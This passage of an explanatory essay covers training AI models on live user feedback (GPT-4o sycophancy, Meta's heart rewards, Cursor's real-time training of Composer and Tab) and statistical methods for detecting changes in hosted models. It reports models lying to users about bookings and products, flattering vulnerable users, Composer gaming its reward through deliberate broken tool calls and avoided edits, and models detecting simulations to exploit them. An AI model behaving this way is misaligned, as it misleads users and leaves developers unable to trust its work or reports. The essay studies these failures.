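Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to notice.

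Standard tests also gave little warning. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training on ratings, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples could even improve the scores while the harmful behaviour remained.

These experiments show what training on user ratings can do, but they don't establish what it did to GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues used simulated users and acknowledge that some of the users' behaviour was unrealistic, particularly in the advice setting. The main experiments also rewarded only approval, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with several other signals. The researchers did find the same pattern in another family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

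### A live test at Meta

An experiment at Meta came closer to OpenAI's training, with real users and several rewards. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can add to an answer from Meta's chatbot. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of answers, so the researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and different weights for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts:

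| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's goodbyes are a clear case of feedback exploitation. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

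Han and colleagues explain the lower helpfulness score by saying that training can have only a limited effect, so the more of it goes into earning hearts, the less is left for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o is similar. It believes the changes in its update weakened the effect of the main reward. At Meta, however, the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the cause is known. Such evidence is scarce. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most research on how training increases sycophancy is observational, and it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

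The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues consider the middle version a good compromise and judge that helpfulness and safety largely held up. They also recommend using predicted hearts to help decide which models to release, because the predictions closely matched the results of ten earlier live tests. They combine these predictions with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since predicted hearts mostly measure a positive tone.

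### What users think later

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of the online discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or similar behaviour, slightly more than the share that expressed serious concern. Some users compared the behaviour to techniques that therapists use. If users like flattering answers, calling them a fault may seem presumptuous. The best answer to this objection is to ask the same people again once they know how things turned out.

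Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of each conversation. For the other, a language model first simulated what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs, and the rating came afterwards. Language models played the customers during training, and 200 people then tested the results. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They rated it once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met the requirement:

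| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown the two assistants nearly tied, with the worse one very slightly ahead. A decision was worth −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. Users of the worse assistant averaged below 0, so they would have done better to buy nothing. That assistant had learned to make false claims about products, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

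Simulating the outcome gives a model an early estimate of a slow label, as Spotify's predictions of podcast listening do. The simulation can contain errors, but the assistant cannot raise its score by giving the customer false hopes, because its answers do not affect the simulated outcome. Outcomes are much easier to simulate for a television, which either has 8K resolution or doesn't, than for advice about a marriage. Participants also learned the outcome during the session, so the experiment did not test how people judge advice months later.

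Ratings from a real chatbot show a similar gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or wrote every message in a relationship dispute. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. But it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know they had been misled. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers. They also leave out any later regret that users never came back to report.

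In its first account of the update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which a company might measure by how often people return. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this measure would also favour sycophancy. The researchers asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants reported their intentions straight after one conversation, so the study doesn't show what they went on to do.

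Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood after each session than those with a neutral one, and increasingly so over time. Yet they reported lower satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people, but a company that looked only at session ratings would have missed the lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

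Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots more sycophantic than any ordinary model it examined did not polarise people's choices. It also found no significant rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024. However, every model it tested was sycophantic to some degree, so the April 2025 rollback removed an extreme case of a common fault.

### Changes to the release tests

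After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also planned to give some releases an extra trial with volunteers and to improve its offline and A/B tests.

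OpenAI did not say what score on the new tests would block a release or how it would measure long-term satisfaction. A fixed set of test prompts should catch a model that flatters everyone, as the April version did. The results of Williams and colleagues suggest that such a set could miss a model that flatters only the users who reward flattery, unless the prompts resemble those users' conversations. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, an effect that tests cannot detect without a user's stored history.

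The company also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information and that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations. With such notice, outsiders would not have to infer from the model's answers that something had changed.

Commercial pressure to please users remained. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave its next main model, GPT-5, stricter safeguards but restored a warmer tone in October 2025 after users said they missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That month, the head of ChatGPT was aiming to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article in the Hungarian technology outlet PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

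## Cursor's coding model: a new version every five hours

OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, whereas in March 2026 Cursor described a method that let it release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Composer is an *agent*, a model that reads a project's files, runs commands and edits the code when a developer asks for a change. The developer usually responds within the hour, for example by keeping the edit or complaining about it, and Cursor trains the next version on those responses.

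Companies usually train coding agents with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulator can copy a developer's computer closely, but that the developer is much harder to copy. Training on real sessions removes the error that comes from simulating the developer.

### One cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

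1. Developers work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's parameters, and adjusts them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint on stored test tasks to see whether it has become significantly worse.
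5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint.

The new versions went to people who used Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, the best known of the tests. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers. The median request is only 390 characters long and needs 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public tests. Smaller tests cover other behaviour, such as whether the model follows instructions and leaves the code alone when a developer only asks a question.

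Tests like these can miss slow change if each version only has to match the one before. Suppose every release makes the model 0.5% less likely to edit code when it should. No single comparison would find a significant difference, but after a week of five-hourly releases the model would edit about 16% less often. A comparison with the version from a week earlier would show the decline.

### The Tab model

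Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a developer's next change, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. At that rate, each step could draw on 25 to 33 million requests, though many of them produce no suggestion.

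Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had used a separate filter in 2022 that hid suggestions with a low score. Cursor trained the suggestion model itself, with rewards like these:

- 0.75 for an accepted suggestion
- −0.25 for a rejected one
- 0 for showing nothing

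If a developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated and also accounted for a suggestion's size.

The model released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users benefited because fewer unwanted suggestions interrupted them. For example, a user who previously saw 100 suggestions and accepted 30 would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

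The size of a suggestion matters because small ones are easy to accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, but later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose developers accept 40% of ten-character suggestions and 25% of 80-character ones. Per 100 suggestions, the short ones add 400 characters of code and the long ones add 2,000. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code, which takes longer to measure than acceptance but is closer to what developers want.

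### Why the data have to be fresh

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule a model uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Data are *on-policy* if they were produced by the version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* if they came from another version, usually an earlier one.

Cursor's method depends on this distinction because it uses a *policy gradient*. The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters θ to raise the average reward J:

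∇J(θ) = average of [R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the developer's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward for that action, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave it. Training makes well-rewarded actions more probable and badly rewarded ones less probable. The formula holds only if the average covers actions that the current policy chose. Each update changes the policy slightly, so Cursor has to release the new version to see what it does.

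Suppose a checkpoint explains each edit in about 300 words, and users respond best to the shorter explanations. An update cuts the average to 200 words, which users like. If Cursor keeps training on sessions from the old checkpoint, it will keep rewarding brevity, and the explanations may shrink to almost nothing. Those sessions contain no complaints about missing explanations because the old checkpoint always explained its edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that off-policy training like this can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

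Importance weighting, which Twitter used on its advertising data, can in principle correct for data from an older version of the model. Each session gets a weight equal to its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. But a coding session contains many actions, and their ratios multiply. If the new version is 5% more likely to take each of 100 actions, the session's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A few sessions with very large weights would then dominate the estimate, which is already noisy enough that Cursor needs large batches to make progress even with data from the version being trained.

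The five-hour cycle works because feedback arrives within about an hour. The label delay divided by the update interval (D/U) is roughly 0.2, so most of a version's feedback arrives while that version is still in use. If feedback took six hours, all of it would arrive after Cursor had replaced the version it concerned. An operator that wants on-policy data therefore can't make the update interval shorter than the label delay plus the time needed to train and test. Twitter's advertising model didn't have this limit because it could learn from a late click regardless of which version had chosen the ad.

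Small departures from on-policy data are tolerable. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about the simulated part of Composer 2's training, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says that a training step took 5 to 15 minutes and a simulated session could take as long or longer, so the model had often changed by the time a session ended. Waiting for every session to finish would have left about half the processors idle, so Cursor accepted some staleness and reduced it by loading new parameters mid-session.

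### Composer's results

In A/B tests among Auto users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that can release several versions a day could add to them quickly.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit had to last to count as kept. A user can keep an edit for an hour and remove it the next morning after a colleague reviews the code. The first two measures probably overlap with the responses that Cursor turns into rewards, so, like the thumbs ratings in OpenAI's tests, they are not an independent check.

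### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer. The first involved *tool calls*, the structured commands the model uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

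This can happen even if broken calls are never rewarded. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving a hard task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a genuine attempt is −0.6, so training makes attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 100%, other actions, including broken calls, become more probable. Cursor has discarded the examples with broken calls, so training doesn't penalize them. On easy tasks, attempts usually earn a positive reward, so the model keeps making them.

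Cursor fixed the flaw by including broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a reward of −1 for a broken call makes an attempt the better choice again. With a reward of −0.5, an attempt would still score worse than a broken call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

The second case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but Composer's incentive to avoid editing never reversed, whereas Tab's reward favours making a suggestion once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues attribute the difference to a quirk in the reward function, which they do not describe. Left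 alone, the quirk would have made the share of responses with edits fall steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and stabilised the share by changing the reward function.

A model that avoids risky edits can even improve the measure in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose developers make 200 requests. They keep 90% of the model's edits on 140 easy requests and 50% on 60 risky ones:

| | Model always edits | Model asks a question on half the risky requests |
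|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 200 | 170 |
| Edits kept | 156 | 141 |
| Share of edits kept | 78% | 83% |

The share of edits kept rises even though developers get less usable code. Readers can check for this with Tab because Cursor published the change in the number of suggestions as well as the acceptance rate. Cursor did not report how the number of edits changed in the Composer 1.5 test.

### Whether users expose the cheating

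Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects and scores responses. But they argue that the cheating is more likely to be noticed. A simulator just gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas real users who need working code complain, which helps developers find the flaw.

They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it must be better. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help with reward hacking, which occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

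The argument works best for faults that users notice at once. If the code doesn't run, a developer finds out in minutes and the complaint reaches the next training step. Training on real sessions also leaves the model no simulation to detect. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that earn a better reward there.

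Even so, neither of Cursor's two examples clearly shows users exposing a problem. Engineers found the unnecessary questions by watching the edit rate. Cursor discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so any irritation those calls caused could not show up in the training data.

Users don't catch faults that they like. They gave Meta's chatbot hearts for its needless goodbyes, and Han and colleagues discovered the fault by reading its answers. A coding model could similarly earn approval by ending each task with a confident report that everything works, when a more honest report would list the model's doubts. It might also learn to take shortcuts only with developers who accept edits without reading them, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations targeted the users who rewarded manipulation.

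Late discoveries are the other weakness. Suppose Composer writes code with a security hole, and the developer finds it after 14 days. By then, the edit has counted as kept and earned a positive reward, and Cursor could have released about 67 more checkpoints. If each made the same mistake in 100 edits, there would be some 6,700 more holes. The developer will probably report the problem to colleagues rather than to Cursor, since nothing connects it to a session two weeks earlier. If Cursor does hear of it, the original session will be 67 versions old, too old to use as on-policy data. Cursor could still turn the flaw into a simulated task or a release test.

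A simulator can catch some of these faults much sooner, because it can run a security scan or a hidden set of tests as soon as the model finishes. Other checks can reveal cheating that raises the simulated score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to write it again. Once, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an external library. Automated monitoring tools found both workarounds without involving users. Users might not have objected, since recovering a lost function from a cache is a good solution for someone who just wants it back.

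To trace a fault discovered late, Cursor needs to know which checkpoint wrote the code and to have kept a copy of it. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but the change from one training step to the next compresses to a few gigabytes, and Cursor can rebuild the model exactly from these changes. If each five-hourly update also compressed to about 5 gigabytes, two weeks of updates would take up only 335 gigabytes. Cursor could then rerun the old version on the original request, which would be much harder with Monolith's constantly changing parameters.

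### Feedback on longer tasks

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background, returning to the user every few hours or less often. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

If a developer used to respond every ten minutes and now responds every three hours, Cursor gets one judgement for every 18 it used to get. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so each judgement would have to be about 4.2 times less noisy for the average to be as precise. Judgements of finished, tested work may well be that much less noisy, and they would also reflect faults that don't show up in the first hour.

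It would be less clear which action the verdict applied to. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints at the point of the mistake. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools. With the reminder, the model might give the wrong tool a probability of 1% instead of 30%. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards its probabilities with the reminder, for that turn only. This helps with errors that Cursor can already identify, but a developer's verdict that the result is poor doesn't show where the mistake was.

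Long tasks also conflict with the five-hour cycle, because an eight-hour task outlasts the version that started it. Cursor could let the old version finish, but the feedback would then be off-policy. It could switch versions during the task, as in its simulated training, but then no single version would be responsible for the result. Or it could release new versions less often.

Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average. With 100 such versions on a five-hour cycle, it would have 480 checkpoints to test every day. But each organisation would supply only a small part of the feedback, and the method needs large batches, so collecting enough data for most versions would probably take longer than five hours.

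### Later models and other companies

Few developers of coding agents are known to train on live use so quickly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, says developers still mostly collect user feedback passively and use it offline, extracting it from stored logs for a later round of training. The paper calls on-policy feedback particularly valuable and suggests using more of it in continuous training. GitHub used reinforcement learning to improve a Copilot model that suggests a developer's next edit, but it describes several major updates since the model's launch rather than several a day.

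An outside group has tried to reproduce Cursor's method for Tab. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor extension that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. The group did not have enough real users, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score on new examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. The experiment shows that the training procedure works, but Cursor's method is meant to avoid using a language model in place of users.

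Cursor's practice may have changed since March 2026. The announcement of Composer 2.5 emphasises simulated tasks, and it had 25 times as many of these as Composer 2. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* presents a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, on data including trillions of tokens from developers' work with agents in Cursor. Neither announcement mentions releases every five hours. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the product became Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

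## Testing from outside whether a hosted model has changed

Cursor can compare a new checkpoint with the previous one because it has both. Its customers use a *hosted* model, which runs on the provider's machines and which outsiders can reach only by sending prompts, often through an *API* (an interface for other programs). To find out whether the model has changed, they have to compare its answers at different times, and those answers vary somewhat even when the model hasn't changed.

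### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
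| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require several searches, answered exactly | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that ran exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

The last two rows come from the same answers. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, but more of the programs were correct once the marks were removed. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed in the opposite direction, and its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance explains little of these changes. When Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did, compared with 27% between the two versions.

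The prime-number result attracted the most attention and criticism. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and Confino (2023) reported in a Fortune headline that ChatGPT's accuracy had dropped from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. Because every correct answer in the first test was "prime", the change in the usual guess looked like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability.

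The revised paper, the source of the table's figures, tests the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version's 84% does not necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, whose composites were harder because they left out numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor. A model can classify 16,450 as composite from its last digit without being able to test whether 17,077 is prime. The June version also did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap.

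Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to a developer whose software has stopped working. Chen and colleagues' comparison was easier than most because OpenAI offered both dated versions side by side. They knew that the model had changed and only had to find out how.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to check for a change that nobody has announced. It uses a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of random draws come from the same distribution. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers to each from both a reference and the API. The reference can be a copy of the model with published weights (its trained parameters), or the same API at an earlier date.

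The test then measures how far pairs of answers to the same prompt agree, by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. Its statistic, a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

agreement within the reference set + agreement within the API set − 2 × agreement between the sets.

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers agree in 20 positions on average, two API answers in 22, and one of each in 18. The statistic is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To judge whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

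The test needs no labels, so it avoids label delay. But without labels, it can't show whether the new answers are better or worse.

A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models that they had compressed or *watermarked*, which means altering word choices so that software can later recognise the text. Its power was much lower when the only change was a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. After a model was trained further with one pass through 1,000 examples of code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

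In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of which is one company's service for one model. Nine companies ran these endpoints, which all served versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of one company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that would change the outputs. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

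### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer to each of 100 prompts. The tester also draws 100 answers to each prompt from a copy of the model on their own machine. The test scores each answer by how far its words depart from the local copy's most probable choices, then ranks the API's answer among the 100 local ones. If the API runs the same model, its ranks over all the prompts spread evenly from lowest to highest, so an API with half of its answers among the ten most unusual is running something else.

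The prompts come from ordinary conversations, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. The method reliably detected hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards. But when Zhu and colleagues compressed two of their three models mildly, to 8-bit numbers, the method raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more than chance would produce. It also requires a local copy of the model, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

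A more sensitive method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and record these numbers for the first token of the reply. The numbers fluctuate, partly because the other requests that a server processes at the same time affect the calculation. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and takes the average size of the change across tokens. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.5, −1.4 and −3.4, the changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in size, and the statistic is 0.2.

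Chauvin and colleagues compared this with two other methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | AUC for telling altered models from originals | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

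The method could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They could not confirm any of the changes. Of the four companies they asked, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. The method, which needs them, also can't tell a new model from new software or hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise aims to detect a change, whatever its cause, using few tokens.

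Updating a model every five hours would also make changes harder to detect. To limit false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues report a change only when the statistic is far above the endpoint's own recent average. Constant updates would raise that average, so the monitor might not report any change.

### How many answers an accuracy test needs

Most users care more about whether a model has become worse than about whether it has changed, but establishing that it has become worse takes far more answers from the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several outside studies of changing behaviour, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and finds that none states the resolution of its measurement. A finding of no change is hard to interpret unless readers know the smallest change the study could have detected.

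Suppose that a model's true accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If an auditor collects n answers from each version, the difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard error of

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n).

A test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real fall to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 2.80 standard errors equal to 0.02 gives

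n = 2.80² × 0.1956 / 0.02² ≈ 3,840 answers per version.

A company that releases a version every five hours releases 4.8 a day, so the auditor needs about 18,400 answers a day. At ten cents per coding task, that would cost $1,840 a day. The auditor also has to finish testing each version before the company replaces it. Detecting a fall of one point instead of two would take about 14,700 answers per version.

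Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose 4% of the questions are answered correctly only by the old version, and 2% only by the new one. Accuracy still falls by two points, but only those 6% of questions affect the comparison, and about 1,180 questions in total are enough. But a question set in constant use can end up in the training data, after which the model's score no longer reflects its general ability.

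### Pooling, repeated tests and false alarms

An auditor who can collect only 3,840 answers a day has 800 for each version, which gives a comparison of two versions about a 25% chance of detecting the two-point fall. Pooling each day's answers brings the chance back to 80% if all of today's versions are two points worse than yesterday's. But if only one version is two points worse and the next one is back to normal, the day's average falls by only 0.42 points, which takes about 83,000 answers a day to detect.

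Pooling works best for detecting the kind of slow decline that Cursor's release tests could miss. If accuracy falls by 0.1 points with every release, detecting the drop from one release to the next takes 1.4 million answers per version. Detecting the 3.4-point difference between one week's average and the next takes only about 1,430 answers a week.

Frequent releases also cause more false alarms. A company with a five-hour cycle releases 1,752 versions a year, and if none of them is worse, testing each at the 5% level will raise about 88 false alarms. The auditor could use stricter tests to keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 5%, but would then need about 12,400 answers from each version.

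Checking a comparison before it is finished causes a similar problem. If an auditor checks the results ten times as answers come in and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. *Sequential tests* are designed for repeated checks. The classic one tracks the probability of the answers so far if accuracy is 88%, divided by their probability if it is 90%. Each wrong answer multiplies this ratio by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, and each correct one by 0.88/0.90, or 0.978. The auditor reports a fall in accuracy if the ratio reaches 16 and stops without reporting one if it drops to 0.21. If earlier tests have firmly established the 90%, the test needs about 910 answers on average when accuracy has fallen and 670 when it hasn't. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 1,470.

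For indefinite monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues mention a related tool, the CUSUM chart. It uses the same ratio but resets it to 1 whenever it would fall lower, so evidence of a decline can build up across any number of versions. With 3,840 answers a day, an auditor could allow about one false alarm a year and still detect the two-point fall after about 3,300 answers on average, less than a day's worth.

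That is much better than 88 false alarms, but the chart doesn't show which version is responsible. It also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the model's accuracy had been 89% all along, the alarm would go off about every four days.

### Changes without new weights

A test can correctly detect a change in a hosted model's answers even when the company hasn't updated the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, although nobody had retrained the model.

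From 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This fault's behaviour depended on irrelevant details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

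Users' complaints grew through August, but Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), described the first fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began.

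The sample-size formula shows why the early stage was hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right and every misdirected request fails. With 0.8% of requests affected, accuracy falls to 89.3%, and confirming that drop takes about 28,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. With 16% affected, accuracy falls to 75.6%, and about 104 answers from each period are enough. The real faults did less damage per request, so detecting them would have taken more answers.

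Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too, so an outside tester who asked a thousand questions in one session could have seen the fault in every answer or in none. The fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service.

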